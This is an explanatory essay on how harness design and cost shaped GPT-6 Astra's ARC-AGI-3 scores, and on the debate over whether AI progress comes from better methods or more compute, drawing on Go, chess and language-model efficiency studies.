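ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the scores come from different harnesses.

A language model can use earlier turns only if the harness supplies them again. In the Standard harness, the model can carry written notes through the game, but it loses the rest of its reasoning after each action. If it works out that a lever opens a door but does not write this down, it may have to work it out again. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. It also uses compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary, so that the model can build on earlier work.

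ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts (costs rounded to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
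| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The Provider Adapter runs performed better and cost less at every level. On the combinations of game and effort that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and took less than a third of the time. Much of the extra work in the Standard harness was probably the model repeating reasoning it had lost.

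The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning switched off, 34 points above its best Standard result. That run had little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit must have come from access to the earlier conversation. The loss of reasoning in the Standard harness may also explain why Astra did better there with no reasoning than with a little. A model that cannot reason privately may put more of its thinking into its notes, which the harness keeps.

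ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models from different companies because every model gets the same minimal interface. That interface supplies everything needed to solve the games, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it.

OpenAI had argued in July that the official test put its models at a disadvantage. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports on GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and compaction. With these settings, Sol scored 38.3%, compared with an official 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is almost five times the official score, rather than the three times in OpenAI's title, probably because OpenAI used the public games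 and the official score comes from the semi-private ones. The Decoder also says ARC Prize may have tested Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features available to Claude. If so, the models were not tested under equal conditions despite using the same minimal interface, and part of Opus 5's lead over Sol came from the way they were tested.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's argument. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them and the tester reports them along with the cost. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue".

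A test with Duke University shows why official scores exclude custom harnesses. With a hand-made harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The makers had supplied the strategy. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims 99.95% with Opus 5, which scored 30.16% officially. The 99.95% figure is the vendor's own result and may be on the public games, which anyone can study in advance.

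### Dividing the credit

The comparison that spread most widely was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. As The Next Web warns, this changes both the model and the harness. Adding Sol's result with OpenAI's settings gives all four combinations, as with Rebel and Stockfish on old and new computers:

| | Official harness | With retained reasoning and compaction | Gain from harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
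| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% | 30.5 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 points |
| Gain from model | 54.9 points | 61.6 points | |

The model accounts for 60% of the total gain of 92.1 points if it changes first, and 67% if the harness changes first. The order of the changes matters much less here than it did for chess software. Both percentages are still approximate, because Sol's two scores probably come from different games. Astra's score in the adapter is also so close to 100% that it cannot show any further gain.

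The model could have improved because of a larger training run, a better method or more practice on similar puzzles, but it is hard to tell which. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed the training compute of Astra or Opus 5, so neither can go on a chart of strength against training compute.

ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger logical reasoning, but practice is also a serious possibility. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public, and could have trained it on similar games. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional Witness puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less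 familiar way. Ning thinks these results fit training on data from the same genre, though his test cannot show what Anthropic used. The gain on ARC-AGI-3 therefore probably overstates how much better Opus 5 became at unfamiliar games.

### Cost in place of compute

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task, which it presents as a measure of efficiency. It connects results for the same model at different levels of reasoning, and the resulting curves usually flatten as thinking time increases. A tester can observe the cost without the developer's help. Cost matters particularly here because the score does not penalise thinking between actions, so a model could make very few moves by thinking for a long time about each one, and only the cost would show this.

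Cost mainly reflects the compute used during play and is a poor measure of training compute. A company may recover some of its training expenses through its prices, but an outsider cannot tell how much. A model that is cheap to run but extremely expensive to train, like AlphaGo Zero, would look very efficient on this chart.

Cost is also partly a result of how well the model plays, because a model that works out a game can finish it in fewer turns, and each extra turn adds to the cost. In the Standard harness, Astra's best score came from its cheapest run, while its medium-effort run scored much lower and cost almost twice as much. A line drawn through Astra's Standard results would suggest that spending more made it play worse. Jones, by contrast, could set his programs' compute in advance and measure its effect on strength.

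Prices can change without any change in compute. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives an example from a different benchmark, on which Google's new model, Argon, matches Astra. Argon costs $1.99 a task with a 50% introductory discount, which is 40% less than Astra. When the discount ends it will cost $3.98, about 20% more than Astra. Argon writes 62,000 tokens a task and Astra writes 27,000, but token counts don't measure compute directly either, because a larger model does more arithmetic per token.

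If the semi-private set contains about 55 games, Astra's best Standard run cost around $475 a game and its best adapter run around $340. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. It also estimates that the energy a tester's brain uses would cost 0.067 cents a game as electricity. Per game, the adapter run cost about 27 times the basic human fee and about 500,000 times the electricity estimate. Both ratios compare different kinds of cost, because the fee pays mostly for the tester's time and OpenAI's price covers much more than electricity.

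ARC Prize's leaderboard still has a note that it shows only systems costing less than $10,000 to run. All twelve of Astra's runs cost more than that, so the rule would exclude Astra, the record-holder, from the chart.

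## Method or scale: what people infer from these cases

People who accept the same facts about AlphaGo Zero draw different conclusions from them. Some take it as proof that progress comes from more compute, and others as proof that it comes from good ideas. A third group thinks performance at Go rose sharply because hardly anyone had worked on it before. A fourth thinks the question of method or scale is badly posed, because the new method mattered mainly by making more compute useful.

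### Scale: Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton is a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, the training of programs by reward. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper. During a project of a few years, researchers have a roughly fixed amount of it, so they improve their programs by building in what they know about the problem. This helps at first, but the gains level off, and a program that relies on much more search or learning overtakes theirs.

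Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" starts with chess and Go. Many chess researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game, and they dismissed Deep Blue's search as brute force. Go researchers spent years trying to avoid search, but search won there too, about 20 years later than in chess, when combined with learning from self-play. Sutton sees the same pattern in speech recognition, where statistical programs beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

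Sutton's lesson is about which methods to choose. He singles out search and learning because, in his view, they keep improving as compute grows, while built-in knowledge stops helping. He does not claim that any program would win if it had a big enough computer.

Go fits Sutton's bitter lesson well. AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and hand-designed features of its predecessors and became stronger. Chess fits less neatly, since Stockfish relied on hand-written evaluation rules until 2020, 23 years after Kasparov's defeat. Even in Go, KataGo trained faster with some Go-specific knowledge. Sutton could reply that such knowledge helps only in the short term, but he sets no limit on how long the short term may last, so the lesson is hard to refute with any single case.

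### Brooks on the design that remains

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He thought the successful systems still needed a lot of human design, which had only moved elsewhere.

Brooks's main example is the convolutional network, then the usual design for recognising images. It applies the same weights everywhere in the picture, so it does not have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Brooks says that learning this from data would increase the computation by many orders of magnitude. He also describes a network that misclassified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a speed limit sign, an error that people avoid because they know stop signs are red. If engineers fix this by collecting and labelling more pictures, he argues, they are still supplying the knowledge themselves.

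AlphaGo Zero includes this kind of design too. Its network applies the same weights at every point of the board. DeepMind also gave the system the rules of Go, so its search could compute the exact position each move would lead to.

Sutton had already allowed for some of this, writing that modern vision networks keep only convolution and a few similar assumptions. He and Brooks therefore mostly disagree about how much credit such assumptions deserve. A commenter on Brooks's post suggested a useful test for built-in knowledge: it should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Convolution nearly passes, but a hand-written formula for judging Go positions fails because it excludes any judgment its author could not put into rules.

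Brooks also argued that researchers should count the total cost of a solution, including human work and electricity. He warned that training was becoming too expensive for universities and that chips were improving more slowly, and called this unsustainable. Companies have kept increasing training compute so far, and Grok 4 used over a thousand times as much as AlphaGo Zero. But he was right that universities couldn't afford the largest runs, and counting the total cost would have prevented the confusion over AlphaGo Zero's four chips.

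### Method: Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite conclusion from AlphaGo Zero, two days after DeepMind announced it. He had long argued with the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI project could "foom", meaning improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson thought an AI system's basic design mattered less than accumulated knowledge and specialised components, which many companies would supply.

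Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that progress in Go was evidence against Hanson's position in several ways. DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and got a better player. The new program was also simpler, with one network instead of two, yet a single laboratory was far ahead of everyone else. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having beaten a professional to being far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky had expected such speed mainly from AI systems that improve themselves. AlphaGo did not, so he concluded that rapid gains were possible even without self-improvement. He wrote that he would have lost money betting against gains this fast.

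Yudkowsky's essay begins by listing the program's merits, starting with its use of only four TPUs. It used those chips to play, while thousands of others probably generated its training games. He mentions Google's chips as a possible reason nobody else could build such a program, but he doesn't say how much computation replaced the human knowledge.

KataGo's results are mixed evidence for his case. They show that a better method could remove the need for most of the compute, which supports his emphasis on ideas. But the reduction came from many modest improvements, some of them specific to Go, which looks more like Hanson's picture of accumulated detail. DeepMind's lead was also short. By 2019, Facebook and a programmer at a trading firm had their own superhuman programs, although DeepMind had helped them by publishing its method.

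Hanson replied that Go was too narrow to settle the argument, which was about whether one system could outpace the rest of the world at a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another of the many simple tools in computer science that beat humans at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. Most real software combines such tools in complicated ways, and managing the complexity is usually the hard part. He thought the complexity of the human brain was better evidence about general intelligence than the simplicity of one Go program, though he accepted that neither view was easy to prove wrong.

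Hanson was right that one game is weak evidence about general intelligence. One reader of his exchange with Yudkowsky suggested that AI systems that keep gaining abilities over many years without becoming more complex would be stronger evidence. In a later comment under Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo thought much the same could be said of OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. They combined a simple standard design with a great deal of compute and beat many specialised programs. General-purpose models have since become much more capable, which counts against Hanson's expectation that broad ability would require a complicated assembly of parts. Some complexity remains in their training data and surrounding software, as seen in GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

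The evidence gives less support to the idea of one laboratory far ahead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, and the top ten, from several companies, lay within about 0.2 units of each other, which puts the leading laboratories a few months apart. Language models have shown that a simple design can be very general, but laboratories other than its inventors use it too.

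### Effort: innovation against industry

Paul Christiano attributes the jump in Go to how little people had invested in it. When a few hobbyists and small companies work on a problem, a large, well-equipped team can make years of progress at once. Once a field is worth billions, many teams are looking for improvements, and somebody has usually tried a weaker version of each good idea before anyone finds the version that works best. He therefore expects heavily funded AI to advance fairly smoothly.

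Yudkowsky expects AI to advance by innovation, so that a team with an important insight can leap ahead of even rich competitors. Christiano disagrees. He expects AI to behave like an industry, where progress comes from many teams making many improvements and spending is a good guide to its speed.

Chess offers some support for Christiano, because programmers worked on it steadily for decades and its largest jump was only four to five years of progress. But AlphaGo Fan's lead was hardly bigger, at five to six years without adjusting for hardware. The contrast is clear only if we include AlphaGo Zero, which came two years later and after a great deal of spending.

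Yudkowsky's complaint about choosing a smooth metric in hindsight applies to this view more generally, because somebody can find a steadily rising measure for almost any advance. ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the choice matters. The best official score rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months, although the companies involved were among the most heavily funded in the world. Christiano could answer that nobody had worked on those games before March 2026, but then his view predicts smooth progress only on measures that people have already spent years trying to improve.

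The combined scale of Ho and colleagues is a fairer test than a measure picked after the event. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model should score 50% when the two are equal. The fit doesn't use dates or compute, yet the resulting capabilities rise roughly linearly over time, while individual benchmarks go from very hard to nearly solved within months or a few years. This supports Christiano's view, though averaging over many benchmarks will smooth out a jump that affects only a few of them.

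Ho and colleagues also found that the trend line steepened in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, shortly before the first models trained to reason at length appeared. Their method for detecting such changes gave false alarms in 38% of simulations without any acceleration, so the finding needs support from other evidence. Even if the acceleration is real, it is a change in the rate of progress, not a leap of several years like AlphaGo's.

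In November 2021, Yudkowsky offered Christiano a different counterexample, EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from very little play. He thought the report, if true, contradicted Christiano's view in an area where DeepMind had made a substantial effort. But EfficientZero's advance was to learn from less experience, and a program can do that while using more compute on each piece of experience.

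### Complementarity: why the shares may not add up

The remaining view is that a new method matters because it lets people use more compute. Self-play, for instance, let DeepMind make good use of thousands of machines. On this view, AlphaGo Zero's strength can't be divided into a share from method and a share from scale, because the effect of each depends on the other.

Suppose an old Go program is rated 2,000 with little compute and 2,300 with a lot. A new method adds 50 points at low compute and 500 at high compute:

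| | Old method | New method | Gain from method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low compute | 2,000 | 2,050 | 50 |
| High compute | 2,300 | 2,800 | 500 |
| Gain from compute | 300 | 750 | |

Going from the old program on the small computer to the new one on the large computer gains 800 points. If the computer changes first, that change adds 300 points and the new method adds the other 500, or 62% of the gain. If the method changes first, it adds only 50 points, or 6%. Both calculations are correct. They differ because 450 of the points appear only when the new method runs on the large computer, and each calculation credits those points to whichever change comes second.

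Two other ways of dividing the credit do not add up to the 800-point total. Introducing each change on its own gains 50 points for method and 300 for compute, or 350 altogether. Removing each change from the finished program loses 500 and 750 points respectively, or 1,250 altogether, so experiments that remove one component at a time can credit the components with more than the whole improvement. Averaging each change's two figures gives method 275 points and compute 525, which add up to the total, but the equal split of the 450 points that depend on both changes is only a convention.

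The efficiency gain is just as unstable, because it depends on the rating chosen for the comparison. If the large computer provides 1,000 times as much compute as the small one and ratings rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase adds 100 points with the old method and 250 with the new one. To reach 2,050, the old method needs about 3 times as much compute as the new one. To reach 2,300 it needs 100 times as much, and to reach 2,800 it needs 100,000 times as much.

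Grace's estimates for chess and Go depend on this choice, because she credited software with any improvement that faster hardware did not explain. If the hardware estimate comes from older programs, software is credited with all of the joint gain, such as the 62% above. Hernandez and Brown report in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that she advised treating her figures as optimistic, since people tend to notice and measure the fields that are improving fastest.

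### Evidence from language models

Researchers have started to measure this interaction in language models, where the compute budgets are much larger than in games. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

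They first removed modern improvements from a small Transformer and found that most had made training less than twice as efficient. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from the older LSTM (a network that reads text one word at a time), made training 7.9 times more efficient, while multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Adding published estimates for other inventions and better data brought the total to about 76 times, far below 22,000.

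Most of the missing gain may depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes and compared the compute each needed to reach the same prediction error. At an error of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the Transformer. At a lower error of 2.5, which takes more compute to reach, it needed 29 times as much. The improvements made to the Transformer after 2017, however, gave almost the same benefit at every size tested.

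Extending the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch from the LSTM to an early Transformer accounts for a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 comes from dividing compute better between network size and the amount of training text. Developers following an influential 2020 study had made their networks too large and trained them on too little text, the reverse of the mistake that Neumann and Gros suspect in AlphaGo Zero. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, where successive factors add up.

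This is good evidence for complementarity, but it also partly supports the method view. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists "lumpy" innovations that greatly improve a system among the things that could change his mind. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer alone accounts for 72% of the logarithmic gain over 11 years. But its benefit was large only because developers kept spending more on compute.

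The extrapolation is the weak point. Epoch AI noted that the LSTM experiments in an earlier version of the paper stopped below 10^17 FLOP, while the paper's conclusions extended to 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues also had less experience tuning LSTMs at larger sizes, so a better-tuned LSTM might fall behind more slowly. They report that the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain when the difference between the slopes is 25% larger or smaller.

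Their paper also shows that the rate of progress depends on the baseline used for comparison. One example is a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only some of their weights for each word. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their gain over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two, so by that comparison there is no progress. The same problem would arise in Go if AlphaGo Zero's advantage over Crazy Stone grew with compute while its advantage over AlphaGo Master stayed constant.

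Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated two other causes, training text and model design. They combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of training text from the same years, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Better text was worth a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and better designs a 3.7-fold increase. They concluded that the two gains were mostly independent, because adding the separate effects explained 88% of the variation in test scores. But the gains overlap when measured in compute, since the joint improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, while multiplying the separate factors gives 44.

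The modest factor for model designs agrees with Gundlach and colleagues, since every design in the experiment was already a Transformer. Patel and Han still think work on models was important. In their view, its main contribution was to make larger amounts of compute usable by preventing failures that occur only in large training runs. They compare a small model to a sailboat, which has to choose its cargo carefully, and a large one to a container ship, which can be worth building even if it is no faster.

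### How far apart the estimates are

Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain for language models differ enormously. Ho and colleagues assume that capability depends on training compute F as follows:

capability = k × log F + b

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the method. They measured k within families of Meta's LLaMA models, whose members share a training method, and got an average of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

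e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

As with the Hex frontier, the answer depends heavily on the slope. Different LLaMA families give central estimates from 4 to 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. The formula also assumes that better methods leave k unchanged, so old and new methods follow parallel lines. Ho and colleagues say they did not have enough data to test this.

Experiments on small models give lower figures. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds a figure of about 1.6-fold a year when the data and network size are fixed.

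| Source | Gain per year | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2 to 50) | One researcher's best guess for all stages of training |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 (1 to 50) | Released models on a combined scale |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Gain over the LSTM, extrapolated to typical budgets for notable models, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach | 1.6 | Fixed data and network size |
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | Small training runs with better designs and data, 2019–2025 |

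Studies of real models tend to give higher figures than small experiments. Methods that help more at larger scale would produce this pattern, because real models use far more compute. But the experiments also leave out many improvements, such as the extra training that teaches a model to reason. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by a method that needs scale. Both causes probably contribute, but nobody has yet measured how much each does.

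Agreement between estimates can also mislead, because similar numbers for different quantities do not confirm one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), for example, lists three estimates that all imply a halving of cost or compute every six to eight months. One concerns the compute needed for training, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is based on falling prices.

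### Experiments that would separate the readings

The way to separate method from scale is to fill in all four cells of the table in the Go example. This means running the old method with the new amount of compute and the new method with the old amount. The readings predict different results:

| Reading | Old method, new compute | New method, old compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute alone matters | Nearly catches up | Gains little |
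| Method alone matters | Stays far behind | Is already far ahead |
| Each needs the other | Stays far behind | Gains little |

Sutton's lesson belongs in the bottom row, since he expects knowledge-based programs to level off and general methods to win only once compute is plentiful. In chess, hippke's tests nearly fill all four cells. The result lies between the bottom two rows, because better software helped a lot on an old computer and about twice as much on a new one.

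In Go, KataGo is roughly a case of a new method with old compute. If each of the 50 GPUs that trained AlphaGo Fan's networks for a month could do 5 × 10^12 operations a second and ran at a third of that speed, the training took about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, not counting the self-play games. KataGo used about ten times as much. At the slopes measured in Hex and Connect Four, ten times the compute adds 220 to 500 Elo points. If KataGo was about as strong as the version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for three days and beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, it was probably well over 1,000 points stronger than AlphaGo Fan, and most of that lead would come from method. This is the best evidence in Go for Yudkowsky's side, although Wu knew from the start which approach worked.

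Nobody has published the opposite test, a run of AlphaGo Fan's method with AlphaGo Zero's training compute. Its playing strength might well level off, because its policy network learned from a fixed collection of human games. A test in Hex would take less compute, and repeating Jones's study with an older method would show whether the lines for the two methods are parallel or spread apart.

Such experiments need a rule about tuning. An old method run unchanged on a large computer may do badly only because its settings are wrong. If experimenters adjust it thoroughly, they may end up with something its inventors did not have. Gundlach and colleagues mention a training procedure that researchers long thought unsuitable for Transformers, until others found settings that made it work almost as well as the usual one. Reporting results with and without retuning would show how much of the difference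 comes from adaptation, which is what Christiano wanted to know about chess.

The experiments should also cover several amounts of compute. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method that looks modest or even harmful in a small test could be valuable in a large one. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

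None of this would test Christiano's explanation, which is about how many people were looking for improvements before the jump. Testing it would require comparing many fields, with the money and people in each recorded before anyone knew where the jumps would come.
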